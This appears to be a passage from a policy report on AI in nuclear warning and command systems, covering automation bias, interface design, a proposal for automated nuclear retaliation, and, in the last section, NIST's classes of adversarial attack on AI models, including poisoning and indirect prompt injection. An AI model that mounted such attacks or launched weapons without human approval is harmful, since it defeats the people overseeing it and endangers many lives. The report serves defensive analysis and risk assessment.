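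Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested a failure of the automation, which was a computerised system that guided crews through test procedures. That system kept working throughout, and the fault was a valve that didn't close. They also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance and that eight crews in each condition might be too few. To test awareness, the experimenters had asked operators which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. They have also argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would make laboratory tasks a poor guide to control rooms even if results from many of them were pooled.

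The objection about the valve matters most for a warning crew. When the component correctly detects an attack, the crew's situation resembles the simulator experiment, because the emergency is outside the automation and the automation is working. The experiment gives some reason to think automation would not hurt a trained crew in that case. A false alarm or a missed track is a failure of the component, and the evidence on such failures still comes mostly from students doing simpler tasks.

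### Perimeter

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, call Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", semi-autonomous and describe four steps, based on a 2009 account by Thompson:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership was still active.
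4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

In the four-stage scheme, Perimeter automated the gathering and analysis of information and the transfer of authority. People still decided when to activate it, and an official in a bunker decided whether to launch. Popular accounts of a machine that fires by itself leave out this official, who would have had little information beyond the machine's conclusion. This broad outline is reasonably well established, but the reliability of the sensors and how much of the system Russia has since changed are not.

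Perimeter waited for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shaking ground, which protected it from the most common early-warning errors, such as mistaking sunlight on clouds for missiles. A common-cause failure was still possible, because an accidental nuclear explosion near the leadership could have both set off the sensors and cut the communication link. Such a system can also encourage patience, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

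### Automatic retaliation for the United States

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States consider its own Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. If such a strike disabled American NC3 before the president could act, there might be no retaliation, and a rival who expected that would be less deterred from attacking. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the country may need an automated response system based on AI, though they acknowledged that the idea "might seem unfathomable".

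One reply is that the United States has other ways to guarantee retaliation. Submarines at sea can survive a first strike, and their crews can wait for an order as long as some link can deliver it. On this view, the money should go into sturdier communications. If the president is dead or unreachable, another person could also decide instead of a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to other people in various circumstances.

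Another reply is that the system could launch by mistake, and how often would depend on what triggered it. If it launched whenever satellites and radar both raised the alarm, it would launch by mistake roughly once every 250 years. That estimate uses the invented figures from earlier, including the fault that sometimes affects both sensors, which give about 11 false double alarms in a million days. No crew would be there to notice that the command posts were receiving different numbers. A system that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, would make fewer such mistakes. But it would be no faster than a president who waits for the first detonations, so it would help only if no one with authority survived.

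Speed also creates risk. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but no one could expect a similar recovery after a nuclear launch.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation might also appeal to a government that wants to frighten a rival. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A computer that launches nuclear weapons without human approval could make a threat believable in the same way.

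Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warns NATO, in vague terms, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In a second version he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if it does. Some read that the launch would remain under human control, and others that Russian AI would launch automatically once early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both cases British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real.

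The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public as participants. They were told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out that statement to make the test harder. The third, in October 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each member read both kinds of threat, in random order.

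| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.56 points) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher | No significant difference | Higher, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Estimated risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.61 points) |

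In the first experiment, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. The MPs' support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated.

Oddly, the MPs thought a launch about equally likely in both cases, at a little under 40 per cent, but were more willing to back down when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate because they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect on the MPs than automating it. Compared with the vague warning, an explicit threat under human control raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on the same scale.

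The results provide some evidence that a state could gain from automating a threat, but only in a scenario where everyone knows that the system exists and is switched on. A real government would have to prove both to its rival. The fictional Russian system also responds to conventional missiles and aircraft in a war that Russia started, whereas Perimeter and the American proposal are meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack. The experiments therefore don't test whether automation would make deterrence of a nuclear attack more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz say that their findings are no reason to adopt such systems. In the first experiment, explicit nuclear threats of both kinds also increased support for British defence spending and reduced support for disarmament, which a Russian planner would have to count as disadvantages.

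### Support for human decisions

Very few scholars want to automate the launch. They disagree more about software that helps people detect, interpret and discuss a possible attack.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that the effect of automation depends on where it is used and how its owners design it, train people to use it and run the organisation around it. Good automation could process information faster, carry orders more reliably and give leaders more time. Poor automation could make a warning system harder to understand, and automation bias might lead crews to defer to it over their own judgement. They also expect states that fear for their ability to retaliate to accept riskier automation than others would. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, favour AI for early warning, for finding weak points in NC3 and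 for verifying arms control, but want a human in the loop for all targeting and use. Herbert Lin argued in 2025 for weighing the advantages and disadvantages of each use separately.

A simple version of that weighing compares the benefit *B* of a component that works with the cost *C* of one that fails. If *p* is the probability of failure, automation is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pC*

or, rearranged, when *p* is smaller than *B* / (*B* + *C*). For a program that predicts when a radar will need a spare part, a failure might cost ten times what a success saves, and the program would pay for itself as long as it failed less than about once in 11 times. If a failure in missile warning costs a million times as much as a success is worth, *p* must be below about one in a million. These ratios are invented, but they show why one can accept AI in maintenance and refuse it in warning without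 any contradiction.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to know *p*. Engineers can count failed predictions about spare parts, but for nuclear attacks they have only simulations, and a failure rate measured that way is only as reliable as the simulation. Advocates of a moratorium can therefore argue that states should keep machine learning out of nuclear warning and decision-making until somebody can show that *p* is small enough. Case-by-case review can also miss the combined effect of several programs. A program that filters tracks, another that labels them and a third that summarises the labels for the president may each pass review, but together leave nobody who has looked at the original data.

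Defenders of case-by-case review can answer that keeping AI out doesn't make *p* zero. The old systems fail too, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed, and a moratorium could block a component that would have caught such a failure. A moratorium would also need a definition that separates learned models from the rule-based software that warning systems have used for decades. Other states would have few ways to check compliance, because satellites can't detect a change of software.

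Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine-learning tools were not mature enough to work without human control on tasks as risky as nuclear operations. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still have too few real attacks to learn from. This shortage favours a moratorium on versions of the track-screening component that act by themselves. The argument is weaker against the sorting version because the crew can still see every track, although a crew that never scrolls down would lose much of that protection.

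### What governments have promised

Schwartz and Horowitz write that the United States, Britain, France and China have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in NC3. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. A 2022 working paper by Britain, France and the United States applies similar wording to all three countries. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

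These are all policy statements, not treaties. None provides for inspection, and a later government could withdraw its country's statement. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

The Biden–Xi wording would permit all five versions of the track-screening component, because even the version that calls a conference by itself does not decide to use a nuclear weapon. The American and three-country promises also cover actions that are critical to informing that decision. Calling a conference may well be one, and labelling a track could be another. But the documents don't list the critical actions or specify whether a crew with 30 seconds to object counts as human control.

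Automation can be dangerous even when it is limited to analysis. A Soviet program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, and people made every decision based on its estimates. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a 1990 report by a US intelligence advisory board, write that the Soviets fed it mainly data that confirmed their fears. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

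## Designing the interface between crew and machine

In the labelling version of the track-screening component, the crew has the final say on every warning. Congress also wants people involved at the other end of the chain. Hays cites a policy statement in the 2025 defence authorisation act that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order. But an operator who presses "confirm" every time the component displays "attack" also takes a positive human action. How much the crew adds depends partly on the interface, which consists of the displays, alerts, controls and procedures the crew uses to work with the component.

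### Measuring reliance

A crew's over-reliance rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that it accepts, and its under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. In the earlier formula for the reliability of a component with its crew, these rates are 1 − *c* and *u*. The tired crew in that example caught four of ten wrong labels and overruled 10 of 990 right ones, so its over-reliance rate was 60 per cent and its under-reliance rate was about 1 per cent. The fresher crew's rates were 20 per cent and 0.2 per cent.

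Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. A crew may also accept a wrong label because they have nothing to check it against, or because their orders require them to. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with a biased operator. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is good.

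A single over-reliance rate can hide the errors that matter most. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, the component missed three attacks and raised three false alarms. A crew that caught all the false alarms and none of the missed attacks would have an over-reliance rate of 50 per cent, and so would a crew that did the reverse. The assessor therefore needs separate rates for "attack" and "harmless" labels.

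### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. Their findings do not support the stronger claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

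The crew made the wrong decision even though the ship's screens showed the correct data. This counts as under-reliance in the broad sense, but the crew may never have consciously rejected the data. The large displays in the combat centre did not show altitude. Operators had to read it from a small numerical display and work out for themselves whether the number was rising or falling.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries made the opposite error and shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a mistake by an automated aid, made worse by an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary gives more detail on the Tornado. The Patriot system classified the aircraft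 as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

These two cases can't be used to estimate how often crews wrongly accept or overrule these systems, because nobody counted the times crews did so correctly. They do show that an instruction such as "trust the system" or "trust your judgement" would have helped one crew and harmed the other. Both crews needed a quick way to check the one fact on which their decision depended. On the Vincennes that was whether the aircraft was climbing, and in the Patriot battery it was whether the object flew like a missile.

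### How often people follow bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on AI with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, seeing each for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right or wrong.

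People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know enough about AI to be impressed by it but too little to see its limits. However, these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure the AI's influence more directly than error. The data are also sparse at the top of the scale, as only 25 participants answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

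Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets changed about 8 per cent of their answers to match it, and the comparison group changed about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age and practice performance.

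The paper also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure appears to include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. The table roughly corrects for this by combining the paper's counts with accuracy in the practice rounds, where cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. This assumes that each group was as accurate in these trials as in practice.

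| Estimated outcomes | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Of 100 wrong recommendations** | | |
| Participant already had the same wrong answer | 48 | 23 |
| Participant changed from right to wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Total accepted (over-reliance) | 66 | 31 |
| **Of 100 right recommendations** | | |
| Participant already had the right answer | 52 | 77 |
| Participant changed from wrong to right | 10 | 11 |
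| Total rejected (under-reliance) | 38 | 12 |

On this estimate, the cadets did better on both measures, but the paper finds a difference only in automation bias. Most of the wrong advice that people accepted matched a mistake they had already made. To measure how much harm a component does, an assessor must therefore also test the crew without it.

The comparison can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, and they were much better at the task. A member of the public who was right 52 per cent of the time did barely better than chance. The cadets also took part three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar.

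Half of the AI's advice in these experiments was wrong, which is no better than chance, so a participant who knew that would have been right to ignore it. Ignoring a component that labels 99 tracks in 100 correctly would be a serious mistake, but its rare errors may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. We therefore cannot infer the rate of over-reliance in a warning crew from the 31 per cent estimated for the cadets.

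### Why officials might distrust a machine and still follow it

A 2023 exercise seemed to show the opposite. For *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) asked policy and technical specialists to play national security advisers in a crisis between four fictional countries. They had to decide whether to adopt AI for merging data, supporting decisions and choosing targets, and how to use it as the crisis worsened. The players expressed more confidence in human sources than in machines, but the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the exercise, did not measure the difference.

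This need not conflict with the experiments on automation bias. The exercise recorded the opinions of specialists who had time to discuss an unfamiliar system and AI researchers to ask them difficult questions, whereas the aircraft task recorded what members of the public did within seconds. A person can sincerely distrust AI in a meeting and still accept its label at a console when there is no time to do anything else.

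The results also overlap. When both advisers were described as extensively tested, Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often for the human than for the AI. They favoured the AI only when both advisers were still in testing. The players in the exercise complained that they lacked full accuracy statistics and did not know how the military had tested the systems. Some worried that leaders would overestimate a machine's accuracy, and several warned that people overestimate human intelligence too.

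One explanation that came up in the exercise was that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human source but not an algorithm, so the same official could reject a good output and later accept a bad one. The players still wanted to keep the systems on during the crisis, partly to gather evidence of how well they worked.

### Attention, workload, skill and time

Operators become less attentive when errors are rare. If a component mislabels one track in 100 and an operator checks 30 tracks in a shift, most shifts will contain no error. Each error-free shift makes checking seem more like wasted effort, so operators increasingly over-rely on the component.

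One effect of workload is to limit how many labels an operator can check. The specification allows for 60 tracks at once. If a proper check took 20 seconds, one operator would need 20 minutes to check them all, which could be the whole time available in an attack. The operator will have to accept most labels unchecked, and over-reliance on those labels is 100 per cent, however sceptical the operator is.

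Skill affects reliance as well. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Crews that lose the ability to read tracks because the component always does it for them will probably rely on it more. However, the study compared different people and did not follow anyone whose skill was fading.

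The effect of time pressure is harder to separate from that of difficulty. Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft.

### Raw data beside the verdict

The first design choice is whether the crew sees only the label or also the readings behind it. For a missile track, those readings might be a plot of brightness over time, the path across the satellite's view and the position of the sun. If the screen shows only "attack, 0.93", the crew can accept or reject the label but can't check it against the readings.

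In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, the picture hid one of the three identifying features, so participants could no longer confirm the answer themselves. They followed the advice somewhat more often in these rounds. This is indirect evidence that visible data may help, but the effect is small and the experiment did not compare two displays of the same case.

Raw data can fail to help, as on the Vincennes, where the altitude was available but in a form that a stressed operator could misread. Drawing altitude as a rising or falling line would have made it much easier to use. For the track-screening component, the crew should see a few readings that separate missiles from the most likely false alarms, with a typical example of each alongside. A screen full of numbers would provide the raw data but add to the crew's workload.

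At least some of the data must also reach the crew by another route, as direct sensor data did in the false alarm of June 1980, because a brightness plot that passes through the component's software could have the same fault as the label.

A technical expert in the 2023 exercise distinguished between using an algorithm to generate a hypothesis, which people then have to verify, and using it to verify a hypothesis they already hold. Technical participants generally preferred the first. The interface can encourage that use by labelling an alert "possible attack: check radar" instead of "attack confirmed".

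### Showing confidence

A component's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 tracks a 90 per cent chance of being an attack, about 90 of them should be attacks. A component can be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it gives every label 99 per cent confidence when only 95 per cent are correct.

A model calibrated on a trial set can lose its calibration in service if attacks are rarer there, even when the model works perfectly. The invented trial set contained 50 attacks among 1,000 tracks, or odds of 1 to 19. A calibrated score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence must have raised the odds by a factor of 9 × 19 = 171. If only one track in a million is an attack in service, the same evidence gives odds of about 171 to a million, or roughly 1 in 5,800. A screen that still showed "90%" would overstate the probability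 of an attack by a factor of about 5,000.

Engineers could adjust the score to account for how rare real attacks are, but nobody knows the true rate, and it changes in a crisis. A less misleading display would show the strength of the evidence separately, perhaps as "an attack is 171 times more likely than a harmless source to produce this reading", and leave the prior probability of an attack to people who know the political situation. Crews would need training to read it, because they could easily mistake that ratio for near certainty of an attack.

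McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had pilots fly a simulator in icy conditions with an imperfect decision aid. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated continually had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall accuracy, and were more likely to reverse an action that wasn't working. This supports showing confidence for each case, provided that the confidence falls when the aid is likely to be wrong.

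The aircraft experiments tested a cruder signal, a statement that the adviser had been extensively tested. It had no clear effect on the young, university-educated public, but cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 per cent compared with 4.6 per cent). The ratio is safer to use than the percentages themselves, because the paper's summary table gives an overall switching rate for cadets that is about twice the rate in the text.

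Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it may be less reassuring than that. The experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random, so although the cadets responded sensibly to the claim of extensive testing, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A contractor's claim about testing could have the same effect on a warning crew, and the people best trained to respect test results might be the most affected.

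### Judging first

A crew that sees the label "attack" before it looks at the track may look for reasons to agree. Designers can reduce this risk by having operators record their own judgement before the component shows its label. The record also lets an assessor separate the crew's mistakes from those caused by the machine.

Both aircraft experiments worked this way, but neither had a group that received the advice first, so they can't show how much the order helped. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this more directly with 199 participants who used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, and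 the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Warning crews can't choose a more pleasant display, but crews do find ways around procedures that annoy them.

Recording a judgement first can also increase under-reliance. Participants in the aircraft experiments were reminded of their original answer just before deciding whether to change it, which may have encouraged them to keep it. Recording judgements also takes time. If each one took 15 seconds, one operator would need 15 minutes for 60 simultaneous tracks.

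One compromise is to ask operators to judge only the tracks that the component labels "attack", but the system would have to mix in some harmless tracks so that operators cannot infer the label from the request. In an emergency, one operator could judge the track without seeing the label while another starts from the component's output, and they could then compare their answers.

### Explanations

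An interface can offer explanations for the recommendations of a model that nobody can inspect line by line, but these do not necessarily help people make better decisions. Bansal et al. (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) tested explanations with people who judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain.

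Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that reached a similar conclusion. It found that the best designs made people think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

An AI component can output a plausible explanation with a wrong label. If it misclassifies sunlight on a cloud as a missile plume, the explanation may accurately state that the source was bright and appeared to move upwards, even though those features caused the error. An explanation helps when it gives the crew a prediction they can check by watching the source, such as "a reflection should fade within 40 seconds as the angle of the sun changes" (the figure is invented).

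Officials and engineers may mean different things by "explainability". Wehsener and colleagues found that AI researchers used the term for technical methods that analyse a model, while policymakers often meant an expert's ability to tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. A commander who hears that a component is "explainable" may expect someone to be available at any hour to answer questions about it. The specification should state which of the two the crew will get.

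### Alarms and silence

Because nearly every alarm will be false, a crew may learn to dismiss them all. If the component raises one false alarm a day, an operator could handle hundreds before seeing a real attack.

Evidence from real work suggests that frequent false alarms don't always lead crews to ignore warnings. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined warnings of possible collisions at five American control centres. About 45 per cent were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore alerts. Controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, so they could check the alerts themselves. A missile-warning crew, however, would face a far higher share of false alarms and would never gain experience with a real attack.

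Designers can limit the damage by giving each threshold in the specification its own alert level. A faint signal could prompt an operator to look at a track, and only a strong signal confirmed by another sensor would interrupt the whole crew.

Alarms can also be too rare, in which case crews start to treat silence as proof of safety. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure this kind of error because participants always received a recommendation before they could change an answer. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that security staff inspect. A warning system could insert simulated tracks in the same way, but after the false alarm of November 1979, its owners would need very strong evidence that the tracks could never appear beyond the training display.

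### Signs that the system is unwell

An empty screen can mean that there are no missiles, that a satellite has stopped sending data or that the AI component has crashed. The interface has to distinguish between these cases. At a minimum, it should show when each sensor last reported, which sensors are out of service and whether the current track resembles anything in the component's training data. The last of these is much harder to build than a display of when each sensor last reported, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when an object is unlike any in its training data.

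People can ignore such signs even when a system provides them. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. The site had once been part of a military compound. An analyst noted the change in 2019, but the tool that held the note was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that staff ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the target-development platform contained alerts.

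AI's role is less clear. In March, former officials blamed people and stale data, not AI, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators thought over-reliance on AI had contributed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that staff apparently expected the Maven targeting software to notice outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that this was its responsibility. The Pentagon had not published the investigation by mid-October. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. The strike therefore can't serve as an example of people accepting a wrong AI label, but it is a warning about leaving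 users to guess what a system checks.

Operators of the track-screening component could easily overlook a small amber light warning of old data. The system could instead withhold the label until an operator acknowledges the problem, or replace it with "no assessment". Both options take time, and withholding labels too readily would increase missed attacks. The owners should reserve these options for faults that make the label meaningless and use milder signals for other faults.

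### When sources disagree

Suppose the component labels a track "attack" while the radar shows nothing. A program that merges the two results into one score may display "possible attack, 50 per cent", which is also what the crew would see if both sources were unsure. The crew then loses the most useful clue, that one source is probably wrong.

When the satellite and radar disagree, the reason matters as much as the disagreement. With the invented error rates used earlier, a satellite alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. If the missile is still below the radar's horizon, the absence of a radar detection changes nothing and the factor remains 990. If the missile should already be in view, and the radar detects 99 per cent of attacks, no detection is about 100 times more likely without an attack than with one, so the combined factor falls to about 10. Petrov had to work out this difference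 in his head in 1983. A display could show it directly with the words "radar cannot see yet" or "radar should see, sees nothing", and a countdown from one to the other.

Disagreement between people deserves the same care. On the Vincennes, an officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but the ship still fired on it. In a noisy room, people can miss a spoken doubt among the other messages. If the operator's recorded judgement differs from the component's label, the next command post's screen could show both, with the reasons for each, instead of only the version the crew sent.

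A screen that showed every disagreement between sensors would become another source of false alarms, because sensors often disagree for harmless reasons. Designers could highlight only the disagreements that would change the crew's next action. If the crew would hold the same conference whichever sensor was right, it can resolve the disagreement during the conference. But if one sensor's data would justify starting bomber engines and the other's would not, the crew needs to see the conflict before anyone gives the order.

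## Finding how the component degrades under new conditions and attack

The track-screening component's error rates come from a trial set. Once it is in service, the satellites, the missiles and the launches it observes will gradually stop resembling that set. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, can degrade the component even if no enemy interferes.

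An overall accuracy figure may barely register the change. Suppose a share *s* of tracks comes from new conditions, and the component gets a share *a* of the familiar tracks and a share *b* of the new ones right. Its accuracy is then

*m* = (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*

If the component is right on 99 per cent of familiar tracks but only 70 per cent of new ones, and one track in 100 is new, its overall accuracy falls from 99 to 98.7 per cent. An assessor could easily dismiss that drop as noise, even if the new tracks all came from a missile that a rival had just put into service.

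### Too few real examples

Hardly any of the data for a warning model can come from real attacks. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) use "brittle failure" for what happens when an AI system meets a situation outside its rules or training. They note that data exist on the heat signatures of ballistic missile launches. For newer or less tested missiles, engineers may have to add launches simulated with physical models of rocket combustion. Data on failures of the warning system itself are even scarcer.

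A model trained on simulated attacks can learn to recognize signs of simulation rather than signs of attack. In the invented trial set, all 50 attacks were simulated. Suppose the 950 harmless tracks were real recordings, with sensor noise and gaps that the simulator mostly left out. The component could then separate the two groups by how clean a track looks. It would catch all 50 simulated attacks but might label a real missile "harmless" because its track was noisy. Adding more simulated tracks of the same kind would not fix this. A large difference between the component's results on simulated launches and on recordings of real test launches is a warning sign, however few real recordings there are.

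### New missiles and new launch sites

A missile with a cooler motor would produce a dimmer track and probably a lower score. The crew might notice a run of middling scores from one place. If the component is wrong with high confidence, the crew may see no sign of the error.

Hruby and Miller write that ground radars detect hypersonic missiles later than ballistic missiles, and that hypersonic missiles' manoeuvres in flight make the target harder to identify. Developers have little flight data from these missiles, so they would need accurate design information and simulations to train a model.

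In the example, the component might correctly label a hypersonic glider "attack" while its rocket was still burning, but another part of the interface could later lead the crew to doubt that label. One display counts down to the moment when radar should see the missile. If the display still assumes a ballistic path, the countdown will end while the glider is out of the radar's view. The crew would read "radar should see, sees nothing" and cut the likelihood ratio of the evidence from 990 to about 10, although the lack of a detection would not be evidence either way.

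The meaning of a track can also change while its appearance stays the same. If a rival began launching satellites from a site that used to launch only missiles, the component could keep labelling those launches "attack" until engineers retrained it. Repeated false alarms from that site would be the sign of this problem.

### Ageing sensors and software updates

Infrared detectors can lose sensitivity with age. Suppose a satellite's detector lost 2 per cent a year. After five years, every source would appear about 10 per cent dimmer. A faint missile that once scored 0.33 might now score 0.28, below an alarm threshold of 0.3. Because the change is slow, no single day's results would look odd, but engineers can check for it by using the satellite to measure stars of known brightness. Damaged parts of a detector can also register heat where there is none, and those false tracks would keep starting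 at the same point on the sensor.

Software updates cause more abrupt changes. If a ground station starts averaging satellite readings over a slightly longer period, every track looks smoother and the component's scores shift the same day. The team that made the change may think it too small to mention.

An update to the component itself can leave its accuracy unchanged but make its errors harder for the crew to anticipate. If the old version mislabelled 10 tracks in 1,000 and the new version mislabels 10 different ones, both are 99 per cent accurate. But 20 labels have changed, and the crew can no longer rely on their experience of where the component goes wrong. Engineers can find such changes by running both versions on the same stored tracks and comparing the labels one by one.

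### Classes of deliberate attack

An attacker can cause many of the same symptoms on purpose and choose when they appear. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a standard classification of such attacks. It separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces text and other content. It then sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when they occur.

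Attackers of predictive AI aim to stop users from getting timely results (an availability breakdown), make the results wrong (an integrity violation), or extract information about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise). Attackers of generative AI may also aim to get around the model's safeguards (misuse).

| Attack | NIST's term | Possible effect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inputs | Evasion | A missile gets the label "harmless", or a harmless object gets "attack" | The label conflicts with radar or with another model |
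| Corrupted training data | Poisoning | Errors on all tracks, or only on tracks with one feature | Accuracy drops after retraining, or nothing until the feature appears |
| Compromised supplier | Supply chain attack | The model or its software arrives already altered | Delivered files differ from the supplier's originals, unless those were altered too |
| Manipulated text | Indirect prompt injection | A language model omits or misstates a report | The summary doesn't match the documents |
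| Denial of data or service | Availability breakdown | Tracks or labels arrive late or not at all | Missing readings and slow responses |

Most research on deceptive inputs has used photographs, but NIST's image category also covers infrared and radar imagery. Some attacks have occurred outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. The detector sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 that someone had designed to deceive the detector, using simple image edits instead of sophisticated mathematics. These 100 come only from the uncertain cases, so the count leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely.

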